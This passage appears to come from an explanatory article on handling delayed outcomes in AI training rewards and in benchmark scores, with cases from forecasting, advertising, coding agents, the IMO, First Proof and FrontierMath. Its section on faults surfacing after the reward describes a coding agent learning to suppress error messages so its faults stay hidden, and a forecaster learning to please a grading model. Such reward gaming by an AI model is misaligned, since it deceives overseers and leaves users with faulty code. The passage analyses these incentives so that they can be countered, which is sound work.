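The formula applies to *Future-as-Label* because Turtel and colleagues discard questions that the resolver can't answer with high confidence. This removes some wrong labels, but a strict resolver could also discard Nos more often than Yeses, because the news rarely reports that an unremarkable event failed to happen, as Paleka and colleagues note. Turtel and colleagues avoid this bias towards Yes when writing the questions by using only earlier news, but that doesn't prevent it when the questions are resolved. A lenient resolver that treated silence as No would bias the labels towards No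 instead. *Future-as-Label* doesn't report how many questions of each kind were discarded, so the direction of any bias is unknown.

Discarding unresolved questions also changes what the model practises on. Secret decisions and disputed events are hard to confirm, so the training set probably underrepresents them.

### Correcting the label

If the developer knows *F*, there is no need to choose between these errors. Saito, Morishita and Yasui (2019), in *Dual Learning Algorithm for Delayed Conversions*, replace the label *y* with *y*/*F*. An unproved case still counts as 0, but with *F* = 0.40 a proved Yes counts as 2.5. Each proved dismissal represents itself and 1.5 others that are still secret. The training loss for a forecast *q* becomes

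(*y*/*F*)(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *y*/*F*)*q*².

The average of *y* is *pF*, so the average of *y*/*F* is *p*. The expected loss is therefore the same as if every outcome were known, and the best forecast is again 0.30. This is the same correction that recovered the final Brier scores of Forecasters A and B, applied to one question at a time.

It comes at a price. By the formula that Saito and colleagues give, the variance of the corrected loss is proportional to *p*(1/*F* − *p*). For *p* = 0.30:

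| Share proved, *F* | Weight on the Yes loss for a proved Yes | Weight on the No loss for a proved Yes | Variance compared with full information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 0.90 | 1.11 | −0.11 | 1.2 |
| 0.70 | 1.43 | −0.43 | 1.6 |
| 0.40 | 2.50 | −1.50 | 3.1 |
| 0.10 | 10.00 | −9.00 | 13.9 |

With *F* = 0.40, the developer needs about three times as many questions for the same precision.

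The negative weights can also let a few lucky guesses dominate a small batch. When a dismissal is proved, a forecast of 100% has a loss of −1.5, whereas a perfect forecast normally has a loss of zero. The average loss is still correct because the same forecast has a loss of 1 on every unproved case. The problem is much worse with the log score, which normally can't exceed zero. At 0.999, the highest forecast that *Future-as-Label* permits, a proved Yes would score about +10.4.

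Saito and colleagues suggest counting negative losses as zero, which reduces the variance but adds bias that can be large for likely events. With *F* = 0.40 and a true probability of 80%, a forecast of only 56% would earn the best reward under the Brier score.

Li and colleagues avoid the negative weights by correcting the forecast instead of the label. They multiply the model's prediction by *F* before comparing it with the early label, so an honest 0.30 is scored as 0.12, the correct forecast for labels that are Yes 12% of the time. Under the Brier score, this provides no more information than the other correction. Once the trainer subtracts the group's average, each answer's reward is *F*² times what the other correction would give, or 0.16 times in this example. This scaling is useful when a batch mixes fast and slow events, because the slow ones have a small influence instead of a large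 and noisy one.

For both corrections, the developer must estimate *F* accurately from the delays of earlier events. If the developer uses 0.50 when the truth is 0.40, the model learns to forecast 0.24. The developer can't detect the mistake from the early labels, since a 30% chance with 40% proved produces the same share of positive labels as a 60% chance with 20% proved. Li and colleagues therefore train a separate model to estimate the delays, using conversions as they arrive, including those from old clicks. In a live test on the advertising system of the video app Kwai, their method increased conversions by 2.1%.

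Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm used to train most of these forecasters, normally divides each reward by the standard deviation of its group, which can distort forecasts even when the labels are correct. Ye and colleagues prove that subtracting the group's average reward keeps the true probability as the best forecast, but that this division can shift the best forecast away from it. By their formula, if the true probability is 0.30 and a large group of answers clusters tightly around it, the next update's target is about 0.16. In the 2025 experiments, Turtel and colleagues found that 39.3% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90% with the division, compared with 7.9% without it. Developers should remove the division before they address late confirmations.

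### Waiting, or paying now and revising later

Waiting until *F* is close to 1 makes the correction unnecessary, but how much the delay hurts the model depends on how quickly the world changes. In *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction*, Ktena, Myana and colleagues (2019) report that even a five-minute delay in updates could badly harm Twitter's advertising model, because new campaigns appear constantly. Forecasting models are usually trained on old questions, and most of the outcomes have had months to emerge, so waiting does almost no harm and is the best choice. The corrections are more useful for agents that learn from each day's news, such as EvoForesight.

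A third option is to pay a provisional reward and revise it. Twitter's system entered every advertisement as a No straight away and entered it again as a Yes if somebody clicked. If 30 of 100 people click, the model sees 100 Nos and 30 Yeses, and learns a rate of 30/130, or 23%. Ktena and colleagues tried several remedies:

- **Converting the prediction.** Dividing the learned rate by one minus itself gives 0.23 / 0.77 = 0.30.
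- **Reweighting the examples.** Weights based on the model's own predictions compensate for the extra Nos.
- **Reversing the earlier step.** When a click arrives, the system trains on the Yes and also takes a step that opposes the earlier No.

In a week-long live test, each of the first two corrections raised revenue per thousand requests by about 55% compared with no correction. The reversal did well on stored data but became unstable within two days of going live. Its negative weights are one possible reason. It also can't undo the original step exactly, because the model has changed by then.

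Revising only the late Yeses, by entering them a second time, also makes cases of that kind appear in training too often. *Real Negatives Matter* (2021) proposes entering confirmed Nos a second time as well, so that the mix of cases in training matches the real one.

The provisional reward can also be a better guess than No. Of the 88 companies without a public dismissal on 4 June, 18 have dismissed their chief executives, so a label of 18/88 = 0.205 is more accurate than 0. Averaging these 88 labels with those of the 12 proved cases gives 0.30, without negative weights. However, calculating the label requires an estimate of *p*, which the model is supposed to learn. A developer who assumed *p* = 0.20 would label the unproved cases 0.130 and teach the model to forecast 0.235. Repeating the calculation with *p* = 0.235 gives 0.257, and further rounds approach 0.30 if *F* is right.

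*Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to recommend podcasts at Spotify. The real reward is a listener's engagement over 60 days, but the first few days help predict it. The system keeps a probability estimate of the final reward and updates it daily. It outperformed both waiting for the full 60 days and relying on short-term signals alone, and Spotify now uses it.

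A forecaster's early signals are less dependable than a listener's. One possible signal is a grade from a second model, which can assess the quality of the forecaster's reasoning immediately. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* notes that outcomes are also an imperfect measure of reasoning, since a lucky guess can be correct and a well-supported forecast can be wrong. But if the grades are never checked against outcomes, the forecaster will learn to produce whatever reasoning the second model grades highly.

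### A bug found after the merge

A similar problem arises if a developer rewards an AI coding agent as soon as a project *merges* the agent's proposed change, called a *patch* or *pull request*, into its main code. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026), a study of 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents, concludes that a merge is not a reliable sign of quality.

Suppose that on 1 June Halvern merges an agent's patch that calculates how long its warehouse robots can run before recharging. The patch passes every test, and the agent receives a reward. On 22 June, robots begin to stop in the aisles.

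| What Halvern finds | Treatment in accounting terms | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| The merged code always gave wrong answers for batteries below 5% | Adjusting event | Reduced |
| On 15 June another team changed the battery reading from minutes to seconds | Non-adjusting event | Unchanged |
| On 15 June the battery supplier changed the reading in its own software | Non-adjusting event | Unchanged |

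The robots stop in all three cases, but the reward depends on whether the patch contained the fault on 1 June. The agent should not lose its reward for a failure that someone else caused two weeks later, because the penalty would teach it to avoid correct patches.

Software researchers make a related distinction between *intrinsic* bugs, which are introduced by a change in the project's own history, and *extrinsic* bugs, which come from outside, for example from a library or a new requirement (Rodríguez-Pérez, Nagappan and Robles, 2021, *Watch out for Extrinsic Bugs!*). The battery supplier's change caused an extrinsic bug. The intrinsic bug came from the other team's patch, not the agent's.

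A widely used algorithm for tracing bugs assumes that the last change to the repaired lines introduced the bug, which is often wrong. When Rodríguez-Pérez and colleagues checked 1,880 supposed bugs in the cloud software OpenStack by hand, 11.3% were extrinsic, meaning that no change to the project's own code had introduced them, and 29.1% weren't bugs at all. An agent trained on the algorithm's output would have been penalized for many faults that weren't in its patches.

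In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) followed 4,505 merged patches written by agents for 30 days. For 1,032 of them, somebody later merged a fix that touched the same file, but only 203 had a fix that repaired the patch itself. A reward that dropped after any fix to the same file, without a check on what the fix repaired, would penalise about four patches wrongly for each one it penalised correctly.

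Half of the repairs within the 30 days came in the first week, but Takerngsaksiri and colleagues acknowledge that they miss slower fixes, so this doesn't show that half of all bugs surface in a week. In some software, bugs go unnoticed for years. Qu (2026), in *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, analysed 125,183 bugs in the core of the Linux operating system, where developers often label a fix with the change that introduced the bug. The median bug went unnoticed for 0.7 years, according to Slashdot's *How Long Does It Take to Fix Linux Kernel Bugs?*, so a 30-day confirmation period would have missed most of them. The true median is probably higher, because the analysis leaves out bugs that nobody has found yet.

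### When cause or timing is unclear

A developer can often settle when a fault arose by running the old code again:

1. Write a test that reproduces the failure.
2. Restore the libraries and other outside software as they were on the day of the merge.
3. Run the test on the code from just before the merge and from just after it.

If the test fails both before and after the merge, the fault is older than the patch. If it passes both times, something changed later. If it passes before the merge and fails after it, the patch is the most likely source of the fault. However, *An extensive empirical study of inconsistent labels in multi-version-project defect data sets* (2021) stresses that when a failure first appears after a change, this does not show that the change introduced the bug. The patch may have been the first to use a function that was already broken.

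Some faults also have two causes. Suppose the agent's code assumed that the battery reading was in minutes, which was true until 15 June. The fairest test is whether the patch violated a requirement that applied on 1 June. If Halvern's instructions required programmers to check the unit, the missing check was a fault from the start. Otherwise, the assumption was reasonable and the fault should be attributed to the later change.

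For other bugs, nobody can identify the origin. *An Exploratory Study of Bug-Introducing Changes* (2023) began with 120 bugs from two projects, but only 72 had an identifiable change that introduced them, partly because some were extrinsic. Leaving out the rest would favour an agent whose faults are hard to trace. Unlike the answer to a yes-or-no question, a reward can take any value, so if reviewers think there is a 60% chance that the patch was at fault, the developer can apply 60% of the penalty. The average penalty is correct as long as the reviewers are well calibrated.

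### Faults that surface after the reward is final

A coding agent can influence how long its mistakes take to surface. This undermines the corrections that work for forecasts, where the forecaster has no influence over how long Halvern takes to announce a dismissal.

Suppose an agent earns 1 point for each merged patch and loses it if anyone proves a fault within 30 days. If the agent works carefully, 10% of its patches have faults, and 90% of those are proven faulty in time. If it suppresses error messages, 30% of its patches have faults, but only 20% of those are proven faulty in time.

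| | Careful work | Suppressed errors |
|---|---|---|
| Patches without a fault | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Average reward after 30 days | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Average reward, corrected with one shared *F* | 0.76 | 0.84 |

Training would favour suppressing errors, even if the agent never planned to deceive anyone. The correction in the last row widens the gap because it applies the same share to both methods. That share is 37.5%, the proportion of all faults that surface in time if the two methods are equally common. Using a separate value of *F* for each method would give the right answer, but the developer would first have to know which patches hide their faults.

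A longer wait helps if it exposes enough of the hidden faults. In this example, careful work would earn more reward once more than 30% of those faults were found during the wait. For bugs that typically take months to find, the model could be out of use before the wait ends.

Another approach is to lower the score for future damage before the damage appears. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) has agents run the buying desk of a simulated food wholesaler for 90 days. Customers who receive incomplete deliveries order less in later weeks, so an agent could improve its result by neglecting them near the end. To prevent this, the final score writes down stock likely to spoil and deducts a reserve for 28 days of lost orders. This works because the simulator's designers know the formula for how customers react. Nobody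 has such a formula for software, and a flat deduction based on the average patch would lower both methods' scores by the same amount.

Random audits are more promising. After the agent has finished, the developer picks 10% of merged patches at random and has experts search them thoroughly for faults. Each fault they find deducts 10 points, to account for the patches they did not inspect. This is the *y*/*F* correction with *F* = 0.10, but here the developer sets *F*, and *F* stays the same however the agent works. If the experts find every fault, the average reward is 0.90 for careful work and 0.70 for suppressed errors. The rewards are noisy, as always when *F* is low, and audits are expensive.

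Even with audits, a model still has an incentive to write faults that experts overlook. When such a fault is discovered years later, the model that wrote it may no longer be in use. The case is still valuable for training its successor if the developer has kept the patch, a record of the model's work and the reward the model received.

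## Correcting scores after they have been published

An evaluator can correct a published score, although a developer cannot take back a reward once it has shaped a model. Some corrections are routine because the outcome being scored is a figure that its publisher expects to revise. Others are made after someone finds a gap in an accepted proof or a mistake in a benchmark's answers.

### Figures that change after publication

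Statistics agencies often publish an early estimate and revise it as more data arrive. Suppose a question asks whether an economy added more than 150,000 jobs in May, and the agency publishes three figures for that month:

| Release | Jobs added in May | Answer | Brier score of a 0.70 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| First estimate, 5 June | 162,000 | Yes | 0.09 |
| Second estimate, 3 July | 148,000 | No | 0.49 |
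| Annual revision, the next February | 155,000 | Yes | 0.09 |

The accounting test can't determine which of these rows to use, because every revision is later evidence about the same month. The question has to specify which release settles it, for example "according to the agency's first published estimate". Using the first estimate allows quick scoring, but forecasters then have to predict the agency's early errors as well as the economy. The annual revision is probably more accurate, but using it delays the score by eight months. Either release can make a good question if forecasters know which one will be used.

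If the rules don't specify, UMA's voters generally prefer official, final data, according to Polymarket Guide. That works for a car race, where the final result follows soon after the finish, but an agency may revise a statistic for years, and it isn't obvious when the figure becomes final.

Earthquake markets on Polymarket show how a rule can limit which revisions count. The US Geological Survey often changes a magnitude within hours, and in a market called "Megaquake before August?" someone proposed an answer shortly after the first qualifying report, before any revision could appear. Under the precedent in the guide, the market stays open for 24 hours after a qualifying earthquake is listed and then resolves by the latest figure. If the survey lists an earthquake at 7.0 and lowers it to 6.9 the next morning, the earthquake does not count in a market with a threshold of 7.0, but lowering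 it three days later would not change the Yes resolution.

NASCAR officials have overturned early race results after inspections and penalties. A penalty for something that happened during the race is later evidence about the race, so it should change the answer to "Who will win?" but not the answer to "Who will cross the line first?"

Under another precedent in the guide, the answer depends on how quickly somebody proposes one. A proposal that was valid when submitted can stand even if contradictory data appear later. If nobody proposed an answer before the new data appeared, voters must consider all the data. Two markets with identical wording could therefore resolve differently because only one received a proposal in time. Specifying in advance which data release counts prevents this, although a first-release rule needs an exception for obvious glitches, such as a price feed that briefly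 shows bitcoin at $1.

Revisions cause a further problem when a database overwrites the old figure. Paleka and colleagues cite the energy company Enron, which in 2002 drastically changed the earnings it had reported for 1998 to 2001. Many databases no longer contain the original values. A backtest with an as-of date in 2001 would show the system revised figures that nobody outside the company had seen at the time, and a question about what Enron would report would be scored against the wrong answer. A database with two time axes avoids both errors because it keeps each figure along with the period in which it was current.

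### Asking what was already true

Capability results can change for similar reasons. Evaluators can sort these changes the same way, by asking whether the proof, error or flaw already existed when they issued the score.

| What comes to light | Already true when the score was issued? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Referees accept a proof written before the deadline | Yes | Count it in the original test |
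| A reader finds a hole in an accepted proof | Yes | Lower the original score |
| The answer key was wrong | Yes | Regrade every system |
| Someone publishes a solution after the test | No | Keep the old score, but stop using the problem for newer models |
| Graders adopt a stricter standard | No | Report a separate score |

The first row is a *late-verified success*, and the last two are *changed tasks*. Evaluators who confuse these categories may credit a system for work it did later or mark it down under rules that didn't exist at the time.

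### The 2025 Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a contest for school students with a maximum score of 42 points. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35, enough for a gold medal, but the companies had their results checked in different ways.

Only Google DeepMind officially entered the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). OpenAI ran its model on the same problems and announced the result on 19 July. Its own panel of three former medallists reportedly graded the proofs blind and had to agree unanimously (*OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement*). The AI company Harmonic said that the IMO's board had asked companies to hold their results until 28 July. Google DeepMind (2025) announced on 21 July that the IMO's coordinators had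 graded and certified its solutions by the criteria they use for students.

Both are late-verified successes, since grading shows whether a proof was already correct when the model wrote it. If the coordinators had found a gap in a proof, Google DeepMind's score for the contest would have been lower, regardless of what the model could do by then.

The order of the announcements doesn't show which model finished first. In a post quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said the company had not announced on Friday 18 July out of respect for the board's request. This suggests it had a result by then, the day before OpenAI's announcement.

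Suppose a forecasting question had asked whether an AI system would achieve a gold-medal score by 20 July. The answer would be yes under an event rule, but no if the question had required certification by the IMO before the deadline, because the certification came one day late.

### First Proof

First Proof is a project in which mathematicians test AI systems on research problems whose solutions they have not yet published. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) posted ten problems with encrypted answers on 5 February 2026 and invited anyone to try them. They didn't specify a formal grading scheme. They released the answers at 11:59 p.m. Pacific Time on 13 February.

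Google DeepMind could not get internal permission to publish its proofs before the deadline. Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) explain in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* that they emailed the proofs to the organisers at 11:07 p.m., with 52 minutes left, and made them public on 18 February. One of the organisers confirmed that the proofs had existed in time. Without the email, outsiders would have had to trust that the system, Aletheia, had not seen the answers. The email left out one of two proofs for problem 10 by mistake, so it doesn't show when that proof existed. The mistake didn't affect the total, because experts judged both proofs correct.

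The grading took longer. Before the deadline, all three outside specialists accepted Aletheia's proof of problem 8. A colleague then expressed doubts, so Feng and colleagues asked more people, and in the end five of seven experts accepted it. None had found an error, but most thought parts of the argument were vague, and they disagreed about whether it was "publishable after minor revisions". Because this dispute is about the standard, the fairest way to record the result is to report the vote.

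Feng and colleagues reported the split vote and a total of six problems solved out of ten. Others can easily lose details like these when they repeat a score. InfoQ (2026) wrote that experts had approved six of the "10 proposed solutions", but Aletheia had proposed solutions to only six problems and returned nothing for the other four.

OpenAI posted ten proof attempts at midnight on 14 February, a minute after the deadline. It initially thought that its proof of problem 2 was probably correct. On 20 February, it withdrew that judgement in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. It still considered at least five proofs likely to be correct. The proof of problem 2 was flawed from the start, so the correction applies to the result of 14 February. The page shows both the original belief and the reason for the change.

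OpenAI handled an earlier mistake less well. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, who then led its science work, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The model had found solutions that were already in the literature, so the claim was wrong when Weil made it. Weil deleted the post, which stopped it from spreading further but left no correction for people who had already seen it.

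Early verdicts on the whole challenge were also premature. On 14 February, Howlett (2026) wrote in *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* that "the verdict, it seems, is in", four days before Google DeepMind's proofs became public.

### Later rounds and changed standards

The organisers ran the second round themselves. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested four systems between 28 May and 1 June, had referees grade the proofs between 4 and 8 June, and published everything on 10 June. At least two experts read each proof without knowing which system had written it.

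The ProofCouncil system produced nothing for problem 6 because of repeated timeouts at OpenAI, whose models it used. *ProofCouncil* (2026) excludes that problem from its analysis as uninformative, which would change the score from six out of ten to six out of nine, or 67%. An outage reveals little about mathematical ability, but no proof existed when the test ended, so the original result should stay at six out of ten, with a note about the outage. A proof from a later run would be a new result. Organisers should also decide in advance who gets another attempt after a technical failure, since ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's answer to the same problem came from a separate retry.

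The third round, published on 14 October, used ten new problems. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that ProofCouncil got nine right and GPT-6 Astra seven. ProofCouncil's nine doesn't revise its six from June, because the problems were different and their authors' solutions could be up to 12 pages long instead of eight. The scoring had also changed. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that wrong proofs could now receive negative marks, while blanks scored zero. On a scale from −1 to 1, overturning a proof with full marks could lower a system's score by two points, so corrections matter more than before.

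A new standard can make an old proof look worse even if nobody finds a new mistake. In the second round, referees could not rate a correct and comprehensible proof below "minor revisions", however poor its citations. ProofCouncil's proof of problem 2 passed, although it copied parts of a mathematician's argument almost line by line without credit. A journal would probably have rejected it for that. If the organisers later decided to penalise missing citations, they could publish a second score for the June proofs, but the first one would still be correct under the rules of the time.

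The same caution applies when other researchers regrade a test. For *RMA* (2026), at least three experts per problem regraded first-round proofs without knowing who had written them. They could call a proof correct only if it had no substantive error or unresolved gap. Aletheia's vague steps in problem 8 could fail that standard and still need only minor revisions. A middle grade would make such cases easier to record. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) used one, counting a proof as partial if it had a gap that was not central. Ramanujan Machine (2026) had closed the challenge to new submissions on 1 August, before judging them.

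### Errors in FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a collection of difficult mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. It has three tiers of increasing difficulty and a fourth of research-level problems. On 11 May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* warned that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed that most of these flags were valid and promised new scores once people had checked them. The corrected version came out on 12 June. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) implies these totals:

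| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems in the first version | 300 | 50 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 |
| Problems in the second version | 295 | 43 |

Epoch AI corrected or removed 147 of 350 problems, or 42%. The errors were already there when it published the earlier scores, so those scores need restating. But removing problems also changes the task, so a good restatement separates the effect of correcting errors from the effect of removing problems.

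Suppose a system, X, was credited with 20 correct answers out of 50 on a benchmark that then went through the same changes as Tier 4. The evaluator removed two of the problems X had been credited with solving. Of the 12 corrected problems, X gains credit on eight and loses it on one, where its wrong answer had matched a wrong key.

| Step | Correct answers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original score | 20 of 50 | 40.0% |
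| After removing seven problems | 18 of 43 | 41.9% |
| After correcting 12 answers | 25 of 43 | 58.1% |

Nearly all of the increase comes from the answer key. Suppose another system, Y, originally scored 22 of 50 (44.0%) and would score 26 of 43 (60.5%) after the same corrections. If the evaluator rescored only X, X would seem to lead Y by 14 percentage points, but with both rescored, X is slightly behind.

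Corrected and uncorrected scores can coexist for a while even when the evaluator intends to rescore every model. According to Epoch AI's posts, collected in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, scores rose while the rankings stayed broadly similar. Epoch AI first added new scores for a selection of models and planned to add others later. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports a score of 88% for Fable 5 on the corrected Tier 4. Comparing that figure with another model's score on the first version would mix differences in the models' abilities with the effects of the benchmark's errors.

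The type of flaw determines how much work a correction takes. If only the stored answer was wrong, the evaluator can regrade the systems' existing answers. If the wording of the problem was wrong, the systems have to try again, because they were answering a different question. If a coding benchmark accidentally gave systems access to the accepted solutions, the evaluator has to remove that access and rerun them, because regrading can't show what they would have written without it.

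A problem can become unsuitable after a model has been tested on it. Epoch AI also runs a benchmark of 68 Erdős problems, none of which had a known solution in August 2026. Once somebody publishes a solution, later models may learn it in training. Epoch AI can then filter out problems solved before a model's training cutoff and compare all models on the rest. An older model keeps its original score because the problem was still suitable when that model attempted it.

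### A correction procedure

An evaluator can handle all these cases with one procedure, published before the first score:

1. When credible evidence of an error appears, post a dated warning next to the affected scores, as Epoch AI did a month before its corrected version.
2. Establish whether the error existed when the scores were issued. If it did not, leave them alone and start a new version for later systems.
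3. Keep the original score, together with the system's answers and the version of the key used to grade them.
4. Add the restated score beside it, with the date, the reason and the size of each change.
5. Rescore every affected system on the same version and publish the results together. Mark any system that can't be rerun, and leave it out of the new ranking.
6. Set a date, such as one year after publication, after which results are final except for serious error.

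An error is serious if it could reverse a published ranking or overturn a claim that people still rely on, such as the claim that a system was the first to solve an open problem. After the final date, the evaluator adds smaller errors to a public list without recalculating anything.

When evidence arrives after a confirmation period, the evaluator should keep the official answer and record the event in a separate field. Suppose the Halvern question resolved as No on 1 July, and a notice on 8 July shows that Lind was dismissed on 28 May. Under the model wording, a Yes required proof by 30 June, so the No was correct. Changing it would penalise forecasters who had allowed for the chance of late proof. But researchers who want to know how often chief executives leave need the true outcome, which the separate field provides. If the question had used an event rule with no time limit on proof,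 the answer itself should change, at least until the final date.

A short ledger can hold all of this. The first and last rows are invented.

| Result | Event time | Verification time | Resolution time | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lind leaves Halvern in May, with a late notice | 28 May 2026 | 8 July 2026 | 1 July 2026, as No | 8 July: answer kept, event recorded |
| Google DeepMind scores 35 at the IMO | Apparently by 18 July 2025 | 21 July 2025 | 21 July 2025 | None |
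| OpenAI proves First Proof problem 2 | Did not happen | By 20 February 2026 | None, as the organisers did not grade | 20 February: "likely correct" changed to incorrect |
| ProofCouncil solves six problems in the second round | 28 May to 1 June 2026 | 10 June 2026 | 10 June 2026 | None |
| System X takes the 50-problem benchmark | 2 March 2026 | 12 June 2026, with the corrected key | 4 March 2026, as 40.0% | 12 June: 58.1%, with 12 answers corrected and seven problems removed |

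In the first and last rows, the official result came before there was enough evidence to know the truth. A table with a single date column would not show this.

### Can revised results still be useful?

One objection to correcting published scores is that people can't use a score that keeps changing. Someone who cites a score of 40% in April doesn't want to find that it is 58% in June and 56% in August, and readers who compare two papers may not notice that they used different versions. Prediction markets avoid this problem by making their answers final, which is reasonable because they have to pay people.

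Corrections are also expensive. In the second round of First Proof, running ten problems cost $117 for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and $4,799 for a system from the University of California, Los Angeles, and the organisers recruited 30 referees. Nobody could repeat that every time a reader spotted a mistake. Some reruns are impossible because developers withdraw old models.

These are good arguments for revising less often, but not for leaving known errors in place. An evaluator can collect small corrections and release them together once or twice a year under a new version number. If the old version stays online, as the first version of FrontierMath has, readers can still check papers that cite it.

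How soon a score needs correcting depends on the size of the test. On a benchmark with 43 problems, one changed verdict moves a score by 2.3 percentage points. For a system that scores 58%, the standard error from having so few problems is about 7.5 points, so a single correction rarely changes what a reader should conclude, and it can wait. On a set of ten problems, one changed verdict moves the score by ten points, so it deserves an immediate correction, even if it is the only one that month.

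People look for errors selectively, and revising scores less often doesn't change that. A company whose model loses a point for an answer it believes is right has a reason to check the answer key, but nobody has the same reason to check a point the model gained by matching a wrong key. If an evaluator corrects only the errors that companies report, scores will drift upwards with each version. Reviewing every problem avoids this bias. If that costs too much, the evaluator can review a random sample that includes answers marked correct, and use it to estimate how many undeserved points remain.
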